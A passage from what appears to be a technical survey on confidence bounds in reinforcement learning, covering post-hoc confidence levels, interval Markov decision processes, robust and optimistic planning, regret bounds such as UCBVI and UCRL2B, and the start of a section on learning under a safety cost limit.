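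A common measure of the harm is a ratio that equals 1/δ if the interval fails and 0 if it doesn't, where δ is the level the agent quoted. If the level is fixed in advance, the expected ratio is at most 1. If the agent in the example quotes only levels of 0.05 or less, the expected ratio is about 9, and it grows without limit as the number of tries increases.

Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, do the same calculation for significance tests. Let D be the smallest δ at which the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis. For an exact test, D is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A researcher who always quotes δ = D when D is at most some limit C has an expected ratio of

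∫ (1/x) dx from 0 to C = ∞.

The problem arises even with only two levels. If journals accept both 0.05 and 0.005 and researchers quote the stricter one whenever they can, the expected ratio is 1.9. When such a researcher quotes 0.005 for a true hypothesis, the test has wrongly rejected it, so the error rate for true hypotheses quoted at that level is 100%.

The remedy for a fixed list of J levels is simple. To quote level δⱼ, the agent uses the interval for δⱼ/J. Whatever rule it uses to choose, its ratio is at most the sum of the ratios for all J levels, and the expected value of that sum is at most

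(δ₁/J)/δ₁ + … + (δ_J/J)/δ_J = 1.

With the levels 0.05 and 0.005, the agent would compute its intervals at 0.025 and 0.0025, and the expected ratio in the journal example would fall from 1.9 to 0.95. With J levels, the log factor increases by ln J, which is only 2.3 for ten levels.

The agent can also allow every level at once. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose mean is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth M is an e-value. If the agent rejects q when M ≥ 1/δ, its ratio can't exceed M, so the expected ratio is at most 1 even if δ depends on the data. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that a p-value has this property exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value.

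The Beta test therefore allows both repeated checking and a late choice of level, because its bets don't depend on δ. A stitched sequence doesn't automatically allow a late choice of level, because its λ depends on δ. The guarantee on the ratio applies at one stopping time the agent chooses, and doesn't cover using a different level at every check. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) reviews similar results for confidence intervals.

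There is still dispute over how useful an expected ratio of 1 is as a criterion. *Axioms for validity* (2026) calls the arguments for it heuristic and suggests that its main attraction may be the connection to e-values. The criterion is weak. In the corrected journal example, researchers who save the stricter level for rejections are still wrong every time they quote 0.005 for a true hypothesis, though this happens half as often as before the correction. For a safety rule, it is better to fix δ before the run.

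### A guarantee for every accuracy

The accuracy an agent must reach is easier to leave unspecified than the confidence level. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in which the expected total reward of the agent's policy is more than ε below that of the best policy. A traditional PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee fixes ε in advance and bounds N_ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, such bounds hold for all ε > 0 at once and grow only polynomially in 1/ε.

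An ordinary PAC algorithm may stop learning once it is within ε of the best policy, so it can remain ε/2 below that policy in every later episode. A regret bound allows terrible episodes to keep occurring forever, as long as they become rare enough. Dann and colleagues point out that, in a medical setting, an algorithm with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. A uniform-PAC algorithm converges to the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. If its bound on N_ε, the number of episodes in which it is more than ε below the best policy, grows like 1/ε², its regret after T episodes is also at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

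An algorithm that has to learn from new data forever needs intervals that hold at every sample size. Older PAC algorithms had intervals that covered only finitely many episodes, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, those intervals eventually fail. Other algorithms include the logarithm of the total number of episodes in the radius. Their intervals remain valid but widen for actions the agent has stopped trying, so the agent returns to every action infinitely often, including the bad ones.

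Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses the radius

√( (2 ln ln max(e, n) + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n )

for rewards and for the next state's value after scaling. This depends only on the visit count, so it doesn't grow while an action goes untried. The radius ignores the variance, and an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence could take its place. Shares proportional to 1/n² would also have been enough for a uniform-PAC guarantee, but the authors knew of no earlier algorithm for this setting that used them.

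The guarantee covers every ε without adding to the probability of failure, because all the limits hold whenever the confidence intervals are correct throughout the run. A designer can therefore decide after the run which accuracy matters. But the probability that the intervals are all correct depends on δ, which the designer must choose before the run.

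## Planning with a set of plausible models

An agent can use the intervals to plan with a set of plausible models, which contains every transition model whose probabilities all fall within their intervals. For each policy, the agent computes the best and worst results that any model in the set allows.

### From intervals to an interval Markov decision process

Take one state–action pair and call its list of next-state probabilities a row. Each next state s' has an interval from ℓ(s') to u(s'), cut off at 0 and 1. The plausible rows are all the lists q for which

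ℓ(s') ≤ q(s') ≤ u(s') for every s', and Σ q(s') = 1.

The inequalities describe a box with one dimension per next state. The last condition keeps only the part of the box that lies in the probability simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the next states. A model with such a set for every state-action pair is an interval Markov decision process. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) describes it as a set of ordinary decision processes that share their states and actions. The set of plausible models in Fruit and colleagues' algorithm UCRL2B is an interval Markov decision process.

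The set of plausible rows could be empty if the intervals were arbitrary. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) therefore requires the lower ends to add up to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1. Intervals around sample averages always meet this condition, because the averages form a plausible row.

The simplex constraint can also exclude part of an interval without increasing δ, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If an action has only two possible next states, with intervals from 0.97 to 1 and from 0 to 0.05, the second probability can't exceed 0.03.

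### The greedy step

A backup is a planning step that computes the value of a state, here the chance of a later disaster, from the values of the possible next states. It is normally an average of those values, weighted by a known row of transition probabilities, but if the agent has a set of plausible rows instead, it needs the largest and smallest averages that the set allows.

Suppose an action leads to a safe state, a risky state or a hazard. The estimated probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with confidence radii of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02.

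| Next state | Chance of later disaster | Estimate | Interval | Worst row | Best row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Risky | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Hazard | 1 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Average chance of disaster | | 0.028 | | 0.050 | 0.014 |

We find the worst row by starting every entry at its lower end. The lower ends add up to 0.93, so 0.07 of probability remains to be assigned. We add to the hazard's entry first because the hazard has the highest value, and this entry reaches its upper end after an increase of 0.03. The remaining 0.04 goes to the risky state, and the safe state's entry stays at its lower end. The average value is then 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.050.

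For the best row, we assign the same 0.07 in the opposite order. The safe state gets 0.06, the risky state gets 0.01, and the average is 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014.

No other row in the set gives an average above 0.050. In any other row, some probability could still be moved from a less dangerous state to a more dangerous one, which would raise the average. If the row didn't have to add up to 1, the limits would be 0.012 and 0.054.

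The step takes little computation because it mostly involves sorting the next states by value. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, contrast it with an older approach that lists every corner of the set as a possible move in a game. That list can be exponentially long when the set is a box. Their program avoids the list and solves models with a million states in under a minute.

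### The L1 ball

A common alternative to the box limits the total error of the row. The L1 ball contains every distribution q with

Σ |q(s') − p̂(s')| ≤ ε.

Its radius comes from an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. With S states there are 2^S − 2 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given group is off by ε/2 or more in one direction to exp(−nε²/2). A union bound over the groups then gives

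ε = √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / n ).

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses this set and proves that a similar greedy step is optimal. The step adds ε/2 to the probability of the next state with the highest value and removes a total of ε/2 from the probabilities of the states with the lowest values.

In the three-state example, the smallest L1 ball that contains all the plausible rows has a radius of 0.06. Its worst row moves 0.03 of probability mass from the safe state to the hazard, which raises the upper limit from 0.050 to 0.058. The limit rises because the ball allows the entire error to fall on the hazard, whose probability the box had capped at 0.03.

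The comparison changes if the danger is spread over many next states. The table below uses the model with 100 states and 10 actions, and all guarantees hold jointly at δ = 0.05 for a number of tries fixed in advance. In the first case, 1% of tries end in a single hazard and the rest in one safe state. In the second, all 100 next states are equally likely and half of them are disasters.

| Case | Tries | Estimated chance of disaster | Upper limit, box | Upper limit, L1 ball |
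|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare hazard | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.209 |
| One rare hazard | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| 50 of 100 equally likely states | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.699 |
| 50 of 100 equally likely states | 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.520 |

With many equally likely next states, the box allows the estimated probabilities of all the disastrous ones to be too low at once, each by its full radius. In reality, such errors would mostly cancel. The L1 ball accounts for this because its union bound covers groups of states directly. But it ignores the variance, so it is very loose for a rare hazard.

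Fruit and colleagues prove a lemma that if the data show Γ different next states, the sum of √(p̂(1 − p̂)) over the row is at most √(Γ − 1), with equality when those states are all equally likely. With plenty of data, the box's radii therefore add up to at most about √(2L(Γ − 1)/n), where L is the log factor, 15.9 for 100,000 entries. The L1 ball's radius is √(2 × 79.2/n). By this rough comparison, the box is smaller for up to five equally likely next states. If the agent knows which next states are possible, both sets need to cover only those states.

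### Optimistic and pessimistic planning

The agent can use either end of the resulting interval. The action from the worked example has limits of 0.014 and 0.050. Suppose the agent has a second action, which it has tried less often, with an estimated disaster chance of 0.02 and limits of 0 and 0.15.

A pessimistic agent compares the upper limits and picks the first action. This is robust planning, and repeating the backup this way is called robust value iteration. An optimistic agent compares the lower limits and picks the second action. If that action turns out to be good, the agent benefits, and if not, the new data will narrow the interval. UCRL2 and its variants plan optimistically using extended value iteration.

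The two approaches differ most for an action the agent has never tried, where every interval is [0, 1]. An optimistic agent plans as if the action always led to the best next state, and so tends to try it, while a pessimistic agent plans as if it always led to the worst. Optimism is a sensible way to explore when mistakes do little harm, but a poor one when a mistake could be disastrous.

Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that optimistic planning over a broad class of sets is equivalent to ordinary planning with the estimated model plus a bonus for each pair. The bonus is the largest value of

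Σ (q(s') − p̂(s'))·V(s')

over the plausible rows q, where V(s') is the value of next state s'. In the worked example, where a low chance of disaster is good, optimism subtracts 0.014 from the estimate of 0.028. Pessimism adds 0.022.

The agent can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair separately, so it can search over policies and models together one backup at a time. The equivalence matters because this joint search looks much harder than planning in one known model.

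### The chance of ever reaching a bad state

The worked example treated the risky state's 0.2 chance of disaster as known. In practice, that chance comes from another backup and has its own lower and upper limits. If those are 0.15 and 0.25, the first action's limits widen from 0.014 and 0.050 to 0.0105 and 0.055.

For a whole policy π, the agent repeats this everywhere. It sets the value of every bad state to 1 and the value of every other state to 0. In each round it replaces the value of each state that isn't bad with

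U(s) = max Σ q(s')·U(s'), over the plausible rows q for (s, π(s)).

After k rounds, U(s) is an upper limit on the chance of reaching a bad state within k steps. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lower limit. To look for a safer policy, the agent also chooses the action with the smallest upper limit in each state.

If the set contains the true model, these limits are correct without any further probability argument. Suppose the upper limits for k steps are correct in every state. The true row is one of the candidates in the maximum, so the result for k + 1 steps is at least the true chance. By induction, the upper limits are correct for any number of steps. The same argument works for the lower limits.

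With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true model, and the limits then hold simultaneously for every state, policy and number of steps, even if the agent chose the policy after looking at the data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) states the corresponding result for a policy's reward: its value under the worst plausible model is a lower limit on its true value.

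For a fixed horizon of H steps, the calculation ends after H rounds. The chance of *ever* reaching a bad state is the limit as the number of rounds grows, and stopping too soon can give a false upper bound. For example, suppose a machine is estimated to keep running with probability 0.98 at each step, break down with probability 0.01, and finish its job with probability 0.01. Its estimated chance of eventually breaking down is 0.5. If the last two probabilities each have a radius of 0.005, and the interval for continuing includes 0.98, the worst row has a breakdown probability of 0.015 and a finishing probability of 0.005. The correct upper bound is therefore 0.75, and the lower bound is 0.25.

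A program that starts from zero approaches 0.75 from below. If it is set to stop when the value changes by less than 0.001 in a round, it stops after 136 rounds and reports 0.70. The set may well contain the true model, but the reported limit is too low.

Real software has made much larger errors of this kind. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports a test with a known model of 41 states, in which the correct probability was 0.5. One widely used program, MRMC, returned 0 and another, PRISM, returned about 0.19.

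A second calculation fixes this by starting from 1 in the states whose outcome is still open and approaching the limit from above. For the machine, the two calculations are within 0.001 of each other after 342 rounds, and the true limit lies between them. Haddad and Monmege developed this method for ordinary and interval models in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*. A safety check should use the upper value.

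The calculation from above can get stuck if the agent can stay in a cycle of states forever. A state whose only action leads back to itself keeps the value 1, even though it never leads to disaster. Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this by merging such cycles before the calculation starts, as long as the agent knows the support. The problem doesn't occur with discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor, as Strehl and Littman prove for the L1 ball.

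### Are separate worst cases too cautious?

Robust planning assumes the worst row for every pair at the same time, which is unlikely to hold in the true model. Suppose a plan's result depends equally on 20 pairs with independent errors of similar size. The worst-case errors add up to 20 times the limit for one pair, but the standard deviation of the total error is only √20, or about 4.5, times that of one pair.

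Over a fixed horizon, the calculation can even use different rows for the same pair at different steps, although the true row never changes. This added pessimism disappears when calculating the chance of ever reaching a bad state. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that, in total-reward problems without a time limit, switching between rows of a box-shaped set never makes the worst case worse.

Separate sets are popular mainly because they keep planning tractable, since each backup involves only one state-action pair and one sort of the next states by value. If the set links the rows of different pairs, the agent can no longer choose them one by one, and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general.

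When several transition probabilities depend on the same unknown quantities, that link can be used to shorten their intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues consider a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is a known function of the rover's position and the reliabilities of the two channels, which are unknown but the same everywhere. Treating the intervals separately would allow a channel to be bad in one place and good in another. They instead find all the reliabilities that agree with every interval, and use these to shorten each one. The result is still an interval Markov decision process, so the greedy step still works.

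The comparison used the same 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9% confidence for each method. In a rover model with about 190,000 states, separate intervals bounded the best policy's success probability between 0 and 0.80, even after pooling data from transitions with identical formulas. The shortened intervals bounded it between 0.49 and 0.52. In an aircraft model, the range narrowed less, from 0.67–0.81 to 0.72–0.77. Shortening the intervals this way only works if the formulas are right. If no pair of reliabilities fits all the intervals, that is evidence against the formulas, since correct ones produce this outcome with probability at most δ.

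To reduce caution *within* a row, Kueffner and colleagues extend the betting argument behind the Beta test from one transition to the whole row. The gambler now predicts a probability u(s') for every next state, and landing in s' multiplies the wealth by u(s')/q(s'). As before, the confidence set keeps every q under which the wealth is still below 1/δ. This set covers the whole row at every visit count, without a union bound over the entries.

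The set has no simple shape, but the agent only needs the extreme averages. If every next state has occurred and their values differ, the row with the lowest average has

q(s') proportional to m(s')/(η + V(s')),

where m(s') is the number of times s' occurred. A search over the single number η finds the row, and replacing V with −V gives the highest average. This is how the value test bounds a backup.

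The gain depends on the number of next states. For the action with 100 equally likely next states, a gambler who predicts (m + 1)/(n + 100) for each gives an upper limit of 0.74 after 1,000 tries, compared with 1 from the box. The L1 ball gave a slightly lower limit of 0.70, but it holds only for a sample size planned in advance. With three next states, the gain is small. If they occurred 900, 90 and 10 times and δ = 0.05 applies to this state-action pair alone, the upper limit in the worked example is 0.051 with the test on the whole row and 0.052 with three separate Beta tests.

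Part of the remaining width is needed because the agent computes the values of next states from the same data as the transition probabilities, so its guarantee has to hold for every possible assignment of values to those states. If the designer had known these values before collecting data, one Hoeffding interval for the average value would have given an upper limit of 0.57 instead of 0.74. The test on the whole row provides the guarantee for every assignment, but the worst cases of different state-action pairs still add up.

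## From transition error to error in predicted return

A planner uses the estimated transition probabilities to predict a policy's return, the expected total reward of an episode. Small errors in many of these probabilities can add up to a large error in the prediction. An exact formula for how they add up, combined with a Bernstein bound, shows that the total error grows more slowly with episode length than the worst case for each step suggests.

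### The value-difference identity

Take a fixed policy and episodes of H steps. Let V_h(s) be the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode for an agent in state s, and let V̂_h(s) be the same quantity in the estimated model. Both are zero after the last step. If the policy picks action a in state s and the agent knows the reward r(s, a), then

V_h(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s'|s, a)·V_{h+1}(s'),

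V̂_h(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p̂(s'|s, a)·V̂_{h+1}(s').

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting Σ p·V̂_{h+1} then gives

V̂_h(s) − V_h(s) = Σ (p̂ − p)·V̂_{h+1}(s') + Σ p·(V̂_{h+1}(s') − V_{h+1}(s')).

The last sum is the same kind of difference one step later, averaged over the true next states. Repeating the step until the end of the episode leads to the value-difference identity:

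V̂₁(s₁) − V₁(s₁) = E[ Σ_h Σ_{s'} (p̂(s'|s_h, a_h) − p(s'|s_h, a_h))·V̂_{h+1}(s') ].

The expectation is over episodes in the true environment. The identity is exact, and Chen and colleagues prove the discounted-reward version by the same subtraction. Decomposing the difference the other way gives a second identity, which uses the true values V instead of V̂ and averages over episodes simulated in the estimated model.

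Suppose a machine earns 1 in each of 100 steps until it breaks down, and the chance of a breakdown is 1% per step. Its true expected return is 63.4. An agent that estimates the chance at 1.1% predicts 60.8, which is 2.6 too low. By the identity, the first step contributes 0.001 × 60.5 = 0.06 to this error, where 60.5 is the estimated value of a machine that is still running after that step. Later steps contribute less, because fewer rewards remain and the machine may have broken down already. The contributions of all 100 steps add up to 2.6.

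### Bounding the error of one step

Each term of the identity multiplies the error in each transition probability by the value of the next state and sums the results. A crude bound on the term is the L1 distance between the learned and true rows of probabilities times the largest value. Both rows sum to 1, so subtracting a constant c from every value doesn't change the term. If the values range from 0 to H, choosing c = H/2 therefore halves the bound. The bound is still roughly H√(S/n), even if almost all visits lead to next states of equal value.

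The Bernstein radii of the individual entries take the variance into account. Let c now be the average next-state value under p̂. Apart from the 1/n terms, the error is at most

√(2L/n) · Σ √(1 − p̂(s'))·√(p̂(s'))·|V(s') − c|.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Let Γ be the number of next states the pair can reach. The values 1 − p̂(s') add up to at most Γ − 1 over the next states that have occurred, and the values p̂(s')·(V(s') − c)² add up to the variance of the next-state value. The error is therefore at most

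√( 2L(Γ − 1)·Var(V)/n ),

plus the 1/n terms. Fruit and colleagues use this step in their analysis of UCRL2B. The 1/n terms come from all S entries, including next states that have never occurred.

A more direct method treats the value of the next state as a single bounded quantity with n observations. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives

√( 2L′·Var(V)/n ) + 7HL′/(3(n − 1)),

where L′ = ln(4SA/δ) covers one average per state–action pair instead of S entries. The factor Γ − 1 disappears. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gain by the fact that a row of transition probabilities has S dimensions and a value has only one.

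The table applies these bounds to the two cases used earlier to compare the box with the L1 ball: one hazard with a 1% chance, and 100 equally likely next states, half of them disasters. The guarantee is again joint at δ = 0.05, now for 10,000 tries planned in advance. A disaster is worth 0 and any other next state is worth 100.

| Bound on the error in the average next-state value | One rare hazard | 50 of 100 equally likely states |
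|---|---|---|
| L1 distance × largest value | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| L1 distance × half the range | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Entrywise Bernstein with Cauchy–Schwarz | 1.3 | 47 |
| Bernstein for the average value | 0.74 | 2.6 |

The entrywise bound is about five times tighter than the better L1 bound for the rare hazard and about seven times looser when there are many equally likely next states. The direct bound is the tightest in both cases, but it requires values that don't depend on the data.

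### Values computed from the same data

A planner computes V̂ from the same counts that produce p̂, so the values could be highest where p̂ is too high. In the case with 100 equally likely next states, suppose the value function assigned 100 to every next state whose probability p̂ overestimates and 0 to the others. The estimated average would be about 4.0 too high, and the bound of 2.6 would fail in nearly every sample.

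A planner doesn't know the true probabilities, so it can't choose such values deliberately. But if the agent can return to a state later in the episode, the values of the next states depend on the data from that state. A proof has to handle this dependence, and could do so with a union bound over a fine grid of value functions. But the grid would have S dimensions, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to S, and the radius would regain the factor √S. The L1 ball and the box don't need this union bound because they hold for every value function at once.

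If the designer fixed the policy before collecting data, the twin identity solves the problem. The identity contains the policy's true values, which are unknown but not random, so Bernstein's inequality applies. This doesn't work if the agent chose the policy using the data, because the policy's true values then depend on the data.

Azar and colleagues instead use the value function V* of the best policy, which is also fixed. They split the error into two parts:

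(p̂ − p)·V̂ = (p̂ − p)·V* + (p̂ − p)·(V̂ − V*).

Bernstein's inequality bounds the part with V* without any factor for the number of next states. The remaining part is a product of two errors that both shrink as data accumulate, so even a loose bound on it eventually becomes negligible. This can take a very long time, because the loose bound brings back the extra dependence on S.

Leave-one-out analysis avoids most of this delay when the learner has a simulator that draws N next states for every pair. Chen and colleagues consider, for each state s, a copy of the estimated model in which every action in s leads back to s and earns a constant reward. The copy doesn't use the data from s, so its optimal values are independent of the estimated rows for s. With the right constant reward, every state has the same optimal value in the copy as in the estimated model. That constant depends on the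 data from s, but it is a single number, so a union bound over N + 1 grid points is enough. For N = 10,000, this adds 9.2 to the log factor. In the example above, the square-root term of the direct bound would grow by about a third, whereas a factor of √S would make it ten times larger.

Another remedy, a covering argument, works when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The estimated row for step h then uses only data from step h, and the values of the next states use only data from later steps, so the two are independent given the visit counts. The counts depend on the data, so the proof needs a union bound over all possible histories of the counts. The number of histories normally grows exponentially with the number of episodes. The algorithm Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) limits this growth by updating each estimated row only when its visit count reaches a power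 of two. Each row then changes only about log₂ K times over K episodes, which leaves few enough histories for the union bound.

### The law of total variance

Single-step errors add up over an episode of H steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of the next state lies between 0 and H, so its variance can be as large as H²/4. Adding this limit over all H steps gives H³/4, but the true sum of the variances is much smaller.

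Let G be the total reward of an episode under a deterministic policy, and define the surprise at step h as

Z_h = r(s_h, a_h) + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V_h(s_h).

Given everything up to step h, only the next state is random. The surprise therefore has mean 0, and its variance is the variance of the next-state value. The values cancel when we add up the surprises, which leaves

Z₁ + … + Z_H = G − V₁(s₁).

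The surprises are uncorrelated, because an earlier surprise is already known when a later one, with mean 0, occurs. The mean square of their sum is therefore the sum of their mean squares, and for a given starting state

E[ Σ_h Var(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h) ] = Var(G) ≤ H².

This is the law of total variance applied along an episode. The limit H² is loose, since a quantity between 0 and H has variance at most H²/4. A single step can have next-state variance near H²/4 only if its outcome determines almost all of the remaining reward, which can't happen at every step.

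For the machine, the variances of the steps add up to 1,276, which is the variance of its total reward. Bounding each step's variance separately would give a limit of 100 × 2,500 = 250,000 on the sum.

The error bound contains standard deviations, which are square roots of these variances. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their expected sum is at most

√( H · E[Σ_h Var_h] ) ≤ √(H · H²) = H^(3/2).

Using the largest possible value at every step would give a multiple of H². The law reduces this by a factor of √H, which is 10 when H = 100. The errors at different steps don't need to be independent for this to hold. In the machine example, the same error of 0.001 recurs at every step and always lowers the prediction.

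The law requires values and episodes from the same model, whereas the value-difference identity combines estimated values with true episodes, so the law does not apply directly. Azar and colleagues address this by showing that the variances of the estimated values are close to those of the policy's true values, apart from terms that matter less as data accumulate.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, show the corresponding saving for discounted rewards, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. They consider a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and that the agent stays in with probability p > γ. An error in p changes the state's value by roughly |p̂ − p|/(1 − γ)². To estimate the value to within ε, the agent needs about L/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) visits with a Hoeffding bound. Bernstein's inequality multiplies this by p(1 − p), which is less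 than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore needs at least 100 times fewer visits. Their general proof assumes that each action has at most two possible next states, and dropping this assumption multiplies their bound by S, up to logarithms.

### From one episode to total regret

UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, plans optimistically in the estimated model by adding a bonus to the value of each action. With high probability, the predicted return is then at least the return of the best policy, so the regret of an episode is at most the predicted return minus the true return of the policy the agent follows. The identity, with the bonuses included, bounds this difference.

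Azar and colleagues first analyze a Hoeffding bonus proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state-action pair. Over N visits to one pair, the sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. Over T steps spread across SA pairs, the bonuses total about H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

With a Bernstein bonus, the main term for each step is √(Var/n). Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum over all steps by

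√( Σ 1/n · Σ Var ).

The sum of 1/n is about SA times a logarithm. By the law of total variance, the variances over K episodes add up to at most about KH², which is HT because T = KH. The regret is therefore about √(HSAT), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Optimism complicates the use of the estimated variance. At the start of learning, UCBVI gives every state the highest possible value, H, so the estimated values don't vary, although the true values may. Azar and colleagues add an extra bonus to cover the missing variance. Chen and colleagues use a simpler bonus with a larger 1/n term, chosen so that raising the estimated value of any next state never lowers the sum of the average next-state value and the bonus.

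The √(HSAT) rate holds only when T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, T must be at least 80 billion steps. The full bound takes even longer to become informative. Its lower-order term is 2,500·H²S²A times the square of a logarithm, and in this example, at δ = 0.05, that term alone exceeds the largest possible regret, T, until about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. The theorem shows how regret scales, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much reward an agent would lose in a run of realistic length.

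Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, keep the variance in the final result. The regret of their algorithm, EULER, is about √(Q*SAT) plus lower-order terms, where Q* is the largest variance of the reward plus the next-state value under the best policy, over all pairs and steps. EULER doesn't require Q* as an input. It computes upper and lower estimates of each value and enlarges the Bernstein bonus according to the gap between them. If all rewards and transitions are deterministic, Q* is zero and the leading term vanishes. For the machine, Q* is about 39, compared with H = 100 in the worst-case bound. They also prove a bound for environments where the total reward of an episode never exceeds G. Its leading term is G√(SAK), which for a fixed G doesn't depend on episode length.

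### Agents that never start afresh

UCRL2 and UCRL2B learn in an environment without resets, so their regret bounds depend on the diameter D instead of H. D is the largest expected number of steps from one state to another, over all pairs of states, when the agent follows the fastest policy for each pair. Being in a bad state instead of a good one lowers total reward by at most about D, because the agent can reach the good state in at most D steps on average.

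UCRL2 multiplies an L1 distance of order √(S/n) by D. Adding this up over T steps gives a regret of about DS√(AT). Fruit and colleagues report that earlier work from 2018 reduced this to D√(ΓSAT) by using empirical Bernstein intervals. Their analysis of UCRL2B uses a version of the total-variance argument to show that the variances add up to about DT instead of D²T, which reduces the regret to about √(DΓSAT). The factor Γ remains because the algorithm puts its intervals around individual transition probabilities.

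With 100 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and five possible next states per state-action pair, the leading term of UCRL2B's bound is one-twentieth of UCRL2's bound. UCRL2B's bound also has a lower-order term, D²S²A, which reduces its advantage in shorter runs. After 4 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are 60 million for UCRL2B and 400 million for UCRL2.

The lower bound in this setting is √(DSAT), without Γ. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) states a matching upper bound for its algorithm, UCRL-V. UCRL-V puts an empirical Bernstein bound on the probability of every group of next states, which would combine the L1 ball's treatment of groups with the box's use of the variance. There are 2^S groups, but a property of the bounds called submodularity lets the planner find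 the best plausible row by checking only S of them.

The result is best read as an unsettled claim. At step t, UCRL-V assigns each group a failure probability of δ/(8S²A ln t), which is small enough for a union bound over S groups per state-action pair but not over 2^S. Submodularity makes planning fast, but it doesn't by itself show that the true model satisfies all 2^S constraints. With 100 states and a million steps, a plain union bound over all groups would raise the log factor from about 20 to about 85, and in general it would bring back the factor √S.

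### What remains open

Chen and colleagues summarize current results for episodic learning with transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. The agent then has H times as many rows to learn, and the best possible regret rises from √(HSAT) to H√(SAT), which is √(SAH³K) over K episodes. Their version of UCBVI reaches this rate after about S³AH³ episodes, or 80 billion in the example with 20 steps. MVP reaches it for any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the only online algorithm known to do so. These factors can be large, since the one in the proof contains the constant 40,000 and the cube of log₂ K.

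MVP also changes its policy less often than UCBVI, which helps when policies are hard to change. Nobody has shown whether UCBVI needs its long initial phase or whether the proofs are too loose. It is also unknown whether any algorithm can achieve the best possible rate from the start when transition probabilities are the same at every step. The covering argument behind MVP doesn't directly apply to this case because all steps share the same data.

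## Keeping to a safety limit while learning

In the regret bounds above, an error in the learned model reduces only the agent's reward. Many tasks also limit a second quantity. Bura and colleagues mention the power a wireless transmitter radiates, which affects users' health, and how often a self-driving car brakes or accelerates. The agent has to stay within such a limit from the first episode, before it knows how its environment responds.

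A constrained Markov decision process describes this problem. Each state–action pair has a cost between 0 and 1 as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit C. A policy is safe if it meets this limit in the true environment. The agent looks for the safe policy with the highest expected reward, and every policy it follows while learning must be safe. Since the limit applies to an expected value, a single episode under a safe policy can still have a total cost above C.

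Under a safety limit, the best policy may need to randomize, which is never necessary without one. Suppose an episode has one step, in which one action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. With C = 0.5, the best safe policy takes each action with probability 0.5. Whether an action in one state keeps the agent within the limit also depends on the expected cost its policy incurs in other states, so the agent can't plan backward from the last step. Planners instead use a linear program whose variables are the probabilities that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the limit is one more linear inequality.

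### Why optimism alone is unsafe

Suppose an action causes a breakdown with an estimated probability of 0.01, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.03. A breakdown costs 1 in each of the 20 remaining steps, so the expected cost is 20 times its probability. The limit on expected cost is 0.3. In the most favorable plausible model, a breakdown never happens and the expected cost is 0, so an optimistic agent takes the action. If the true probability is 0.02, the expected cost is 0.4 and its policy is unsafe, even though the set of plausible models contains the true one.

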